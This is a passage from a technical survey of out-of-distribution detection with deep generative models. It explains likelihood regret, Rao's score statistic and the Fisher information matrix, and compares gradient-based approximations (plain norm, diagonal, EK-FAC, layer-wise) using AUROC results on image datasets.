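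Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. Their large VAEs had a worse likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images than the standard one, and an overfitted encoder fits unseen familiar images poorly. The regret of familiar inputs then rises too, and overlaps more with that of novel ones. Other work on VAEs supports this mechanism. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder shrank the amortisation gap on Fashion-MNIST training images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive encoder generalises worse, and that limiting its capacity acts as regularisation. *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) likewise links an overfitted encoder to a larger amortisation gap on test data. It also reports that extra parameters help in the layers next to the latent variable and hurt in the others, so where a network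 grows may matter as much as its size. These results suggest comparing the regret of training images with that of held-out familiar images before trusting a threshold, and setting the threshold on the held-out ones.

### Later comparisons and uses

The ablations use only one group's networks, although Xiao and colleagues have released their code and pretrained VAEs for others to rerun. Later researchers have mostly used regret as a baseline or adapted it to new data. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (2021) compares it with the complexity adjustment, the background ratio, WAIC and a new correction that removes a bias from the VAE's likelihood without refitting. With a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST, the corrected likelihood typically reached a perfect or near-perfect AUROC on unfamiliar datasets. Stretching the contrast of the images at test time also improved detection.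 For small greyscale images, then, a correction that takes little compute can replace refitting.

Segmentation software, which outlines structures such as organs in a medical scan, can fail because the scan is unfamiliar or because the outline is faulty. Simon and Briassouli's *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation with β-VAE and Likelihood Regret* combines likelihood regret with a β-VAE to detect both unfamiliar scans and unfamiliar outlines.

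## The score statistic: how far one input pulls the model's parameters

The score statistic, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1948, estimates how much the likelihood of one input would rise if the model's parameters could adapt to that input. It concerns the parameters of the model's density, whereas likelihood regret refits a VAE's encoder without changing the density. The score statistic therefore applies to any generative model with a differentiable likelihood, and it requires one gradient computation instead of a refit.

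Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, motivate the idea with linear regression, where a single outlier can pull the fitted line towards itself. Suppose a line is fitted to eleven points, ten at horizontal positions 0 to 9 and one at 30. Raising the point at 30 by one unit lifts the line at that position by 0.89 units, while raising the point at 5 by one unit lifts the line there by 0.10. Statisticians call these numbers hat-values. Dauncey and colleagues expect a similar effect in a trained generative model, where a training step on an unfamiliar input should change the parameters much more than a step on a familiar one. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind WAIC, imagine adding the test input to the training set and retraining in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep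 Probabilistic Generative Models*. An unfamiliar input should then require a larger improvement in the model.

### The score vector and the Fisher information matrix

The score vector of an input $x$ is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters:

$$s(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

The score vector has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the log-likelihood of a fixed image $x$ changes as that parameter increases. Diffusion researchers use "score" for a different quantity, the input gradient $\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)$, which describes how the log-density changes as the image changes. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) calls the parameter gradient the Fisher score and the input gradient the Stein score.

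Over the model's own samples, the score vector averages to zero. The proof takes one line, because the gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$ and the density always integrates to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[s(x)] = \int p_\theta(x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx = \nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x)\,dx = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The result holds for any parameters, trained or not. The score vector also averages to zero over the training set, but only when the parameters maximise the training likelihood. Neither result implies that the score vector of a single familiar input is small. Each training image pulls the parameters in its own direction, and the pulls cancel only when averaged. Dauncey and colleagues' intuition that the gradient should be small for training points is therefore too strong. A detector needs an estimate of how large the pull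 of a familiar input usually is.

The Fisher information matrix supplies that scale. It is the average outer product of the score vector with itself over the model's samples:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[s(x)\,s(x)^T]$$

Since the average of $s(x)$ is zero, $F$ is its covariance matrix. The score statistic measures the squared length of the score vector relative to this covariance:

$$S(x) = s(x)^T F^{-1} s(x)$$

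If a model has two parameters whose gradients are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 100 and 0.01, an input with gradients of 100 and 0.05 has an ordinary squared length of about 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the first parameter, where a gradient of that size is typical. The input's score statistic is $S(x) = 1^2 + 5^2 = 26$, mostly from the second parameter, where the gradient is five standard deviations from zero. The average of $S(x)$ over the model's samples equals the number of parameters, here 2, because each parameter contributes 1 on average.

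The inverse Fisher matrix also makes the statistic independent of how the model's designer writes the parameters. If someone measures a parameter in units ten times smaller, its gradient shrinks by a factor of ten, but the Fisher matrix shrinks to match, so the statistic stays the same. The plain length of the gradient depends on how the parameters are written, and the approximations that large networks require remove this dependence only in part.

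### Four classical tests and the refit they share

Bergamin and colleagues derive the score statistic from hypothesis testing. They assume that new data come from some member of the same model family, with unknown parameters $\tilde\theta$, and test whether $\tilde\theta$ equals the trained parameters $\theta_0$. Four classical statistics can test this, using the log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$ of the new data, the parameter vector $\hat\theta$ that maximises it, and the Fisher matrix $F(\theta)$ at $\theta$.

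| Test | Statistic | Needs a refit? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (Neyman and Pearson, 1928) | $2[\ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta_0)]$ | Yes |
| Wald (1943) | $(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^T F(\hat\theta)\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ | Yes |
| Score (Rao, 1948) | $\nabla\ell(\theta_0)^T F(\theta_0)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta_0)$ | No |
| Gradient (Terrell, 2002) | $\nabla\ell(\theta_0)^T(\hat\theta-\theta_0)$ | Yes |

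The likelihood ratio measures the rise in log-likelihood, and the Wald statistic measures how far the parameters move. The gradient statistic multiplies the initial slope by that distance. The score statistic is the only one that does not require computing $\hat\theta$, which for a single test image would mean fitting an entire generative model to it.

A second-order expansion shows why the slope can stand in for the refit. Move the parameters from $\theta_0$ by a small step $\delta$. The log-likelihood of $x$ changes by

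$$\ell(\theta_0+\delta) - \ell(\theta_0) \approx s^T\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at $x$. Averaged over the model's samples, $-H$ equals the Fisher matrix, so replace $H$ with $-F$:

$$\ell(\theta_0+\delta) - \ell(\theta_0) \approx s^T\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T F \delta$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives the best step, $\delta^* = F^{-1}s$. Substituting it back gives the best gain:

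$$s^T F^{-1} s - \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^T F^{-1} s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,S(x)$$

The best possible gain from refitting is thus about half the score statistic, so the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the gain, approximately equals $S(x)$. For the same step, the Wald statistic $\delta^{*T}F\delta^*$ and the gradient statistic $s^T\delta^*$ also equal $S(x)$, so all four statistics agree as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

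Choi, Yoon and colleagues reach the same formula from their thought experiment. They keep all $N$ training inputs in the refit, which limits how far the parameters move. If $\theta_0$ is optimal for the training set, the best step becomes roughly $F^{-1}s/N$, and the log-likelihood of the new input rises by about $S(x)/N$. Dividing by $N$ does not change the ranking of inputs, but the much shorter step makes a local expansion easier to justify. Their Fisher matrix averages over training inputs instead of samples from the model, which would make no difference if the model matched the data exactly.

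### A Gaussian with unknown mean

In one model the approximation is exact. Let $p_\theta$ be a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with mean $\theta$ and unit variance in every direction, and let training have found $\theta_0 = 0$. For one observation $x$, the log-likelihood is $-\|x-\theta\|^2/2$ plus a constant. The score vector at $\theta_0$ is $x$ itself, the Fisher matrix is the identity, and the refitted mean is $\hat\theta = x$. The four statistics are then:

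- likelihood ratio: $2\,[\,0 + \|x\|^2/2\,] = \|x\|^2$
- Wald: $(x-0)^T(x-0) = \|x\|^2$
- score: $x^T x = \|x\|^2$
- gradient: $x^T(x-0) = \|x\|^2$

They agree because the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic in $\theta$. For a typical draw in 1,000 dimensions, moving the mean onto the observation raises the log-likelihood by about 500 nats.

In this model, though, the score statistic is equivalent to the negative log-likelihood. Refitting raises every input to the same peak density, so the gain is largest for the inputs that started lowest. The statistic is therefore lowest, at zero, for the origin, which the low-likelihood rule also scores as least novel. When Xiao and colleagues refit the whole VAE, the results were likewise mostly close to those from the raw likelihood. In a deep network, the score statistic can rank inputs differently from the likelihood because inputs with the same likelihood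 can have different slopes.

Likelihood regret, by contrast, measures the encoder's error, because a VAE's exact likelihood does not depend on the encoder. The score vector of that likelihood is therefore zero for all the encoder's parameters, but the ELBO's gradient there is usually not zero. Choi, Yoon and colleagues compute their statistic for VAEs on the encoder's convolutional layers, so it is closer to a quick estimate of likelihood regret than to the classical likelihood ratio, although the formula looks the same. On Glow, they compute it on layers of the flow, where it does approximate a change in density.

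### Changing how the data are represented

A density depends on the coordinates used for the data. Heights in centimetres have a density 100 times lower than the same heights in metres. This constant factor does not change the ranking of inputs, but a non-linear change of coordinates can, because it stretches some regions more than others. Le Lan and Dinh therefore proposed that whether a detector flags an input should not depend on how the data are represented.

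Let $T$ be a smooth, invertible map that turns each input $x$ into $t = T(x)$. The model's density in the new coordinates is

$$\log p_\theta^{T}(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|$$

The volume term on the right depends on the input and on $T$. It does not contain $\theta$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta^{T}(t) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

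Dauncey and colleagues prove this result and extend it to the ELBO of a VAE. The Fisher matrix averages products of score vectors, so it and the score statistic are also unchanged. A flow's own volume term stays in the score vector because it comes from the network's layers and depends on their parameters. The input gradient is not invariant, because differentiating with respect to $x$ keeps the volume term of $T$.

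To show the size of the effect on the likelihood, Dauncey and colleagues converted images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value (HSV), another way to write the same colours. They added slight noise to make the pixel values continuous and computed the volume term pixel by pixel. On the first 20 CIFAR-10 test images, the conversion shifted the log-density by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. Two images with the same density in one colour system can therefore differ by as much as 1.58 bits per dimension in the other, which is more than the 1.07 gap between the average likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow gave CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Twenty images are a small sample, but the shift on those images would be the same for any density, so measuring it requires no trained model. PixelCNN++ avoids this problem because it assigns probabilities to discrete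 pixel values, which have no volume term.

The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues should also be invariant to the choice of colour system, since the volume terms of its two models cancel. Dauncey and colleagues point out that in practice the method reintroduces the dependence, because it corrupts the background model's training images with uniformly random pixel values, and what counts as uniform depends on the colour system.

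The theorem covers one model written in two coordinate systems. Training the same network architecture from scratch on HSV images starts from a different family of densities and will generally produce different score vectors. Dauncey and colleagues caution that invariance does not remove the network's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Invariance removes the distortion due to the coordinates, but any learned preference for simple images can remain.

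### What a neural network does to the assumptions

Rao's theory also implies that if familiar inputs come from the model, $S(x)$ should follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per parameter, the distribution of a sum of that many squared independent standard Gaussians. A detector could then compute its false-alarm rate without held-out data. The chi-square distribution is exact for the Gaussian model because its score vector is Gaussian. For other models, the result relies on the central limit theorem, which requires many observations, but a novelty detector has only one.

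The chi-square approximation can be badly wrong for a single observation, such as one coin toss. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$, the score statistic for one toss is $(x-p)^2/[p(1-p)]$, with $x = 1$ for heads and $x = 0$ for tails. A fair coin gives exactly 1 on every toss, so the statistic has no spread. A coin with $p = 0.01$ gives 99 on heads, which happens once in 100 tosses on average, while the chi-square distribution puts the chance of a value that large below $10^{-22}$. The four test statistics can also differ on a single toss. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads, the likelihood ratio statistic is 1.39, the score and gradient statistics are 1, and the Wald statistic is infinite. The score statistic still averages 1 for both coins, because that result doesn't require a large sample.

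Neural networks also break the assumption that the model is identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different densities. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves a network's output the same, and so does doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it. Bergamin and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix of a non-identifiable model may have no inverse. For example, a one-dimensional, unit-variance Gaussian whose mean is the product $ab$ of two parameters has the score vector $(x-ab)(b, a)$. This vector lies along the same line for every $x$, so the $2\times 2$ Fisher matrix is singular. Ignoring the parameter direction in which the mean doesn't change fixes the statistic, which becomes $(x-ab)^2$ with one degree of freedom instead of two. This fix fails at $a=b=0$, where the score vector is zero for every $x$ even though a refit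 could move the mean onto $x$ and gain $x^2/2$ nats.

The estimated matrix is also singular whenever it is computed from fewer inputs than the model has parameters. Each input adds one outer product, which raises the rank by at most 1, so 50,000 training images cannot produce a full-rank matrix for the roughly 44 million parameters of Dauncey and colleagues' Glow. Any usable version of the score statistic for such a network must therefore replace the matrix with something simpler.

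The size of that Glow also makes the half-the-statistic rule doubtful. With an invertible Fisher matrix, $S(x)$ would average 44 million over the model's samples, which predicts a refit gain of 22 million nats. But an image at 3.5 bits per dimension has a log-probability of about −7,450 nats, so a refit can gain at most about 7,450 nats before the probability reaches 1. The prediction would be possible only if the matrix had a rank below about 15,000. The step $F^{-1}s$ evidently takes the parameters far outside the region where the quadratic approximation holds. Refitting with 50,000 training images, as Choi, Yoon and colleagues imagine, reduces the predicted gain to about 880 nats, which is possible. For large networks, the score statistic is better treated as a measure of local sensitivity than as a forecast of the gain from a full refit. A detector needs only the ranking, but experiments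 have to establish that the ranking is good.

Some of these results hold even if training stops short of the optimum. The single-input expansion is valid around any parameters, the score still averages to zero over the model's own samples, and it still doesn't depend on how the data are represented. But the average gradient over the training inputs is no longer zero, so familiar inputs share a common pull on the parameters in addition to their individual ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues assume in their derivation that this common pull is zero.

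The exact point at which training stops affects detection even when the likelihood has settled. Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with the optimiser RMSProp, both at 3.62 bits per dimension on test images. Against SVHN, the score statistic had an AUROC of 0.794 at one checkpoint and 0.689 at the other. For two checkpoints trained with Adam, the values were 0.766 and 0.733. Practitioners evidently cannot identify the better detector from the likelihood alone.

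The best detector also doesn't have to be the best generator. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with immature Models*, stopped training Glow models early and found that their gradient norms mostly matched or beat those from fully trained models at detection. They attribute this to the gap between the gradient norms of familiar and unfamiliar images. On a varied training set, such as a 32-pixel version of ImageNet, the gap kept widening long after it was large enough for detection. On a simpler one, such as SVHN, it shrank with further training until the two groups' norms overlapped. This finding is hard to reconcile with the intuition that gradients work because the model has reached an optimum. It has less bearing on Rao's test itself, because the norms are a simplified form of the score statistic.

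The chi-square distribution is not a reliable source of thresholds here, because familiar images are not samples from the model, each test uses one observation, and the number of degrees of freedom is unknown when the Fisher matrix is singular. Dauncey and colleagues offer partial support for it, since the logarithms of their layer-by-layer gradient norms look roughly normal, as the logarithm of a chi-square variable with many degrees of freedom should. But many other distributions also have that shape, and a normal-looking histogram does not test whether the width is right. With 10,000 degrees of freedom, the logarithm of a chi-square variable would have a standard deviation of only about 0.014. Bergamin and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each input's statistic with the values for held-out familiar data, which requires no assumed distribution.

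### The Fisher kernel and the Mahalanobis distance

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. In the late 1990s Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler proposed the Fisher kernel, which compares inputs by their effect on a generative model:

$$k(x,y) = s(x)^T F^{-1} s(y)$$

Two inputs are similar under the kernel $k$ if they pull the parameters in the same direction, and the score statistic is the kernel of an input with itself, $S(x) = k(x,x)$. Bergamin and colleagues represent each input by $F^{-1/2}s(x)$ and measure the distance from a new input to the training average. At the maximum of the training likelihood, that average is zero, so the distance reduces to $\sqrt{S(x)}$. In their experiments with a diagonal Fisher matrix, the kernel distance and the score statistic gave nearly the same detector. For one PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the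 AUROCs were 0.7070 for the kernel distance and 0.7067 for the score statistic.

The Fisher kernel also explains a popular detector for classifiers. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes the features $z$ from a classifier's last hidden layer, fits one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and measures the distance to the nearest class mean $\mu$:

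$$(z-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

For a single Gaussian whose only free parameter is its mean, the score vector is $\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ and the Fisher matrix is $\Sigma^{-1}$, so the score statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Bergamin and colleagues extend this result to several classes, provided that the clusters are well separated and equally common. The Mahalanobis score is then a Fisher-kernel distance for a small generative model of the classifier's features, with the class means as the only parameters. This model's Fisher matrix can be computed exactly and is invertible whenever $\Sigma$ is.

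## Gradient statistics in real networks: norms, diagonals and layers

The exact score statistic requires the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column per parameter. The Glow model of Dauncey and colleagues has about 44 million parameters, so its matrix has about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ entries and would fill roughly 7,700 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it would take on the order of $10^{23}$ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

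Researchers therefore replace the matrix with something far smaller. The exact matrix puts gradients of very different sizes on a common scale and accounts for correlations between parameters. Each replacement loses some or all of these properties.

### The plain gradient norm

The crudest replacement is the identity matrix, which reduces the score statistic to the squared length of the score vector:

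$$\|s(x)\|^2 = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha(x)^2$$

Here $s_\alpha(x)$ is the entry for parameter $\alpha$. The norm requires one backward pass per input and no stored statistics, and it still doesn't depend on how the data are represented. However, it doesn't put the entries on a common scale, so the parameters with the largest gradients dominate it.

In deep networks these parameters are concentrated in a few layers. Dauncey and colleagues computed the squared norm of the gradient separately for each layer of a Glow model with 1,353 layers and a diffusion model with 276. (A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step.) Within one layer the values were similar from batch to batch, but between layers they differed by orders of magnitude. If layer A usually has a squared norm of 163,000 and layer B one of 0.14, an unfamiliar input that raises layer B's value to 2.7, about twenty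 times its usual size, changes the total by less than 0.002%. That change is too small to detect against the ordinary variation in layer A.

### One scale per parameter

Bergamin and colleagues keep the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and discard the rest. The diagonal contains each parameter's average squared gradient, which for the 44-million-parameter Glow takes about 176 megabytes. The statistic becomes

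$$S_{\mathrm{diag}}(x) = \sum_\alpha \frac{s_\alpha(x)^2}{D_\alpha + \varepsilon}, \qquad D_\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_\alpha(x_t)^2$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are training images and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. They average over training images instead of the model's own samples because a PixelCNN generates images one pixel at a time, which is slow. Yann LeCun used a similar approximation for another matrix in his 1987 thesis and called it "outrageously simplifying".

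The diagonal version of the score statistic ignores correlations between gradients. Suppose two parameters have gradients with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The exact statistic is 1.05 for an input with gradient $(1, 1)$, which fits the correlation, and 20 for an input with gradient $(1, -1)$, which goes against it. The diagonal version gives 2 for both.

The diagonal also changes which layers dominate. Averaged over the training images, every parameter contributes about 1 to the sum, so a layer with a million weights counts a thousand times as much as a layer with a thousand. The exception is a parameter whose average squared gradient is far below $10^{-8}$, because the constant $\varepsilon$ then makes its contribution close to zero. Dauncey and colleagues point out that the method can lose whole layers this way unless someone tunes $\varepsilon$.

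Bergamin and colleagues compared the two approximations on PixelCNN++, Glow and a hierarchical VAE with three levels of latent variables. They trained some models with dropout, which randomly disables units. The entries are AUROCs for single images.

| Test | Model | Plain gradient norm | Diagonal score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, with dropout | 0.871 | 0.882 |
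| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, without dropout | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Glow, RMSProp | 0.890 | 0.911 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Glow, Adam | 0.771 | 0.875 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Hierarchical VAE | 0.871 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, own training | 0.801 | 0.641 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, public checkpoint | 0.792 | 0.707 |
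| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow, RMSProp | 0.859 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow, Adam | 0.784 | 0.766 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.807 | 0.734 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++, with dropout | 0.267 | 0.954 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Glow, RMSProp | 0.918 | 0.982 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Glow, Adam | 0.566 | 0.964 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Hierarchical VAE | 0.101 | 0.986 |

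The likelihood's worst failures were in the first two tests, where its AUROC was below 0.3 for every model, and both approximations correct them. The cruder approximation performs best on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with all five models. But it does badly when the datasets are swapped, a test on which the raw likelihood's AUROC is at least 0.982.

In the hierarchical VAE, SVHN images tend to have longer gradients than CIFAR-10 images whichever dataset the model was trained on. For the model trained on SVHN, the AUROC of 0.101 means that the SVHN image has the longer gradient in about 90% of random pairs. The plain norm therefore tends to rate SVHN as more novel in both cases, whereas the likelihood rates it as more familiar.

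One possible cause is that the models predict smooth images with narrow distributions. The log-density of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ has gradient $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$ with respect to its mean. This is typically about $1/\sigma$ in size, so narrow distributions give large gradients. Dividing by the gradient sizes seen in training corrects for this, so the diagonal statistic is the safer choice when the kind of unfamiliar data is not known in advance.

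The diagonal statistic is noticeably weaker on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the approximation gets worse as models grow. They also tried a softer rescaling on the public PixelCNN++ checkpoint, raising $D_\alpha + \varepsilon$ to the power 0.75, which lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.707 to 0.688. A power of zero, which is the plain norm, gives 0.792, so the AUROC on SVHN doesn't change monotonically with the power for this checkpoint.

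Three further experiments show how much the numbers depend on the set-up:

- Five hierarchical VAEs with identical architecture and training had a mean AUROC of 0.781 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with a standard deviation of 0.026.
- A simple mixture of 50 Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10 reached only 0.351 against SVHN, which Bergamin and colleagues attribute to its poor fit to natural images.
- On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the method of shrinking the portraits to 32 × 32 pixels mattered more than the choice of statistic. For a Glow trained with RMSProp, the diagonal statistic had an AUROC of 0.656 with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and 0.929 with nearest-neighbour sampling, which copies single pixels.

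### One block per layer

Choi, Yoon and colleagues keep the correlations between parameters in the same layer and set those between layers to zero. The Fisher matrix then splits into one block per layer, but a single block can still be very large. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its block has about 69 billion entries. They compress each block with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker factorisation (EK-FAC), a method from research on training algorithms.

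EK-FAC uses the fact that the gradient of a fully connected layer's weight matrix is the outer product $h\delta^T$, where $h$ is the layer's input vector and $\delta$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs before the activation function.

1. Average $hh^T$ over the training inputs to get a matrix $A$, and average $\delta\delta^T$ to get a matrix $B$. Approximate the block by the Kronecker product $A \otimes B$, which contains every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $B$. The approximation is exact if $h$ and $\delta$ are independent. In the example, the two matrices have 524,288 entries between them.
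2. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$. Together they define directions along which the layer's gradients are roughly uncorrelated.
3. Rotate every training gradient into these directions and record the average square along each. These measured values replace the less accurate ones that $A$ and $B$ imply, which is the "eigenvalue correction".
4. For a new input, rotate the layer's gradient in the same way, divide each squared entry by its recorded average, and add up the results.

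EK-FAC is thus a diagonal approximation along better axes. If the two correlated parameters in the earlier example were weights into the same unit, and the factorisation held, EK-FAC would recover the exact values of 1.05 and 20. However, Kronecker factorisation isn't defined for every type of layer in modern generative models, which is why Bergamin and colleagues decided against it.

Each layer now has its own statistic $S^l(x)$, and these statistics have different scales. Choi, Yoon and colleagues subtract each layer's training mean $\mu^l$, divide by its training standard deviation $\sigma^l$, and take the largest result:

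$$\mathrm{ROSE}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \max_l \frac{S^l(x) - \mu^l}{\sigma^l}\right)$$

The novelty score ROSE (robust out-of-distribution detection score) takes the maximum over layers. A single unusual layer is enough to flag an input, so the layers with the largest gradients can't dominate the rest. But the maximum ignores evidence spread thinly over many layers, and it never flags an input whose gradients are unusually small everywhere. The maximum expected by chance also rises as the network gets deeper. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal values averages about 3.2, and an unfamiliar input has to exceed that in at least one layer to stand out.

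Choi, Yoon and colleagues tested ROSE on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, using CelebA portraits as the unfamiliar data at nine brightness levels from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original. ROSE's AUROC was 0.778 at normal brightness, 0.954 for the darkest images and 0.976 for the brightest, with a mean of 0.883. On the same images, the background-model ratio with random pixel corruption had AUROCs from 0.010 to 0.870. They also tested a rival detector that learns to distinguish images from corrupted copies, and the ratio with three kinds of blurring. None of these methods averaged above 0.556. This is good evidence that detectors built around one kind of corruption generalise poorly to other kinds of change. It's weaker evidence about ROSE in general, because the test covered only brightness changes on one pair of datasets.

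### One number per layer

Dauncey and colleagues approximate each layer's block of the Fisher information matrix by a multiple of the identity matrix. The layer's score statistic is then proportional to its squared gradient norm, with one scale factor per layer.

They justify this by examining small pieces of the Fisher matrix. They drew 1,024 samples from a Glow trained on CelebA, computed the score vectors for a selection of weights in randomly chosen layers, and averaged the outer products. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones. Plots for other layers and for a diffusion model also had a strong diagonal.

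This finding supports the approximation only in part. A strong diagonal justifies using a diagonal matrix, but using a multiple of the identity also requires the diagonal entries within a layer to be similar. Dauncey and colleagues argue that weights in the same layer have similar roles and similar gradients, but their plots cannot confirm this, because the rescaling that makes them readable removes any differences along the diagonal. Small off-diagonal entries can also add up. If 50 weights all had correlations of 0.2 with each other, the variance along their common direction would be 10.8 times that of a single weight. If the correlations had mixed signs, the effect would be much smaller.

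The algorithm requires a trained model with layers $1, \dots, J$ and a small set of familiar images that were not used in training.

1. For each held-out image $x$, compute the log-likelihood and backpropagate once to get its gradient with respect to all parameters.
2. For each layer $j$, compute the squared norm of that layer's part of the gradient, $f_j(x) = \|\nabla_{\theta_j} \log p_\theta(x)\|^2$.
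3. Take the logarithm, $\log f_j(x)$.
4. Fit a normal distribution to these values for each layer, by recording their mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ over the held-out images.
5. For a new image, repeat steps 1 to 3 and use the negative joint log-density as the novelty score:

$$S_{\mathrm{layer}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\frac{(\log f_j(x) - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \log \sigma_j + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi\right]$$

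The last two terms are the same for every image, so the ranking depends only on the sum of squared deviations, each measured in that layer's standard deviations. In the earlier example, the logarithm of layer B's squared norm rises from −2 to 1. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the layer is six standard deviations above its mean and adds 18 to the score, while a layer at its average adds nothing. An unusually small norm raises the score just as an unusually large one does. The method therefore doesn't assume that unfamiliar inputs always have longer gradients, an assumption that the plain norm's results on SVHN contradict.

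The logarithm also removes dependence on the scale of a layer. If someone rewrites the model so that a layer's gradients are ten times larger, $\log f_j$ shifts by the same constant for every image, and so does $\mu_j$. Rescaling individual weights within a layer can still change the score, but it does not change the diagonal statistic. The method has no settings to tune, and for the 1,353-layer Glow it stores only 2,706 numbers besides the model.

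Adding the layers' log-densities treats the layers as independent. Dauncey and colleagues measured the correlation between the log-norms of different layers and found that it was strong between neighbours but fell quickly with distance, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Independence is therefore a fair assumption for distant layers but a poor one for neighbours, and the sum counts the evidence that neighbours share more than once. Montazeran and Köthe found that the scores have a long right tail rather than a normal distribution, and attribute this to the correlation between neighbours. This makes the score unusable as a calibrated probability but does less harm to the ranking. Adding log-densities worked better than combining a p-value from each layer, with a mean AUROC of 0.852 against 0.790 over 20 tests.

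Kwon and colleagues (2020) use the direction of the gradient instead of its size. According to Dauncey and colleagues, the method computes the cosine similarity between an input's gradient in a VAE's decoder and the average gradient during training. Dauncey and colleagues object that the average score vector is close to zero in a well-trained model, so the gradients of familiar inputs have no common direction. The objection is weaker for a model whose training stopped short of the optimum, because the gradients of familiar inputs still have a common direction.

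### Layer-wise norms on 20 dataset pairs

Dauncey and colleagues trained models on five datasets and tested each model against the other four. The datasets were SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (a large, varied set of photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels). The baseline was the typicality test. They also tested groups of five images from the same dataset, adding the five gradients before computing the norms. Adding gradients helps because those of familiar images partly cancel, while those of unfamiliar images of the same kind may point in a common direction. If five gradients have equal length, the squared length of their sum is about five times that of one gradient when they are unrelated and 25 times when they are identical.

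The table gives AUROCs for nine of the 20 pairs.

| Test | Glow, layer-wise | Glow, typicality | Glow, layer-wise, groups of five | Diffusion, layer-wise | Diffusion, typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.875 | 0.860 | 0.999 | 0.557 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.953 | 0.566 | 0.341 |
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32 | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.948 | 0.576 | 0.744 |
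| ImageNet32 against SVHN | 0.801 | 0.892 | 0.998 | 0.621 | 0.878 |
| ImageNet32 against CelebA | 0.300 | 0.286 | 0.851 | 0.357 | 0.284 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.988 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.936 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.697 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.954 | 0.992 |
| GTSRB against SVHN | 0.986 | 0.347 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.466 |

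On Glow with single images, the layer-wise method beats the typicality test on 17 of the 20 dataset pairs, with a mean AUROC of 0.852 against 0.726. Most of the gain comes from models trained on narrow datasets such as faces and traffic signs. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it beats the typicality test by only 0.015, and its AUROC is close to the 0.859 that Bergamin and colleagues obtained from the plain gradient norm of one of their Glows. Its clearer advantage over the plain norm is that it also works when SVHN is the familiar dataset.

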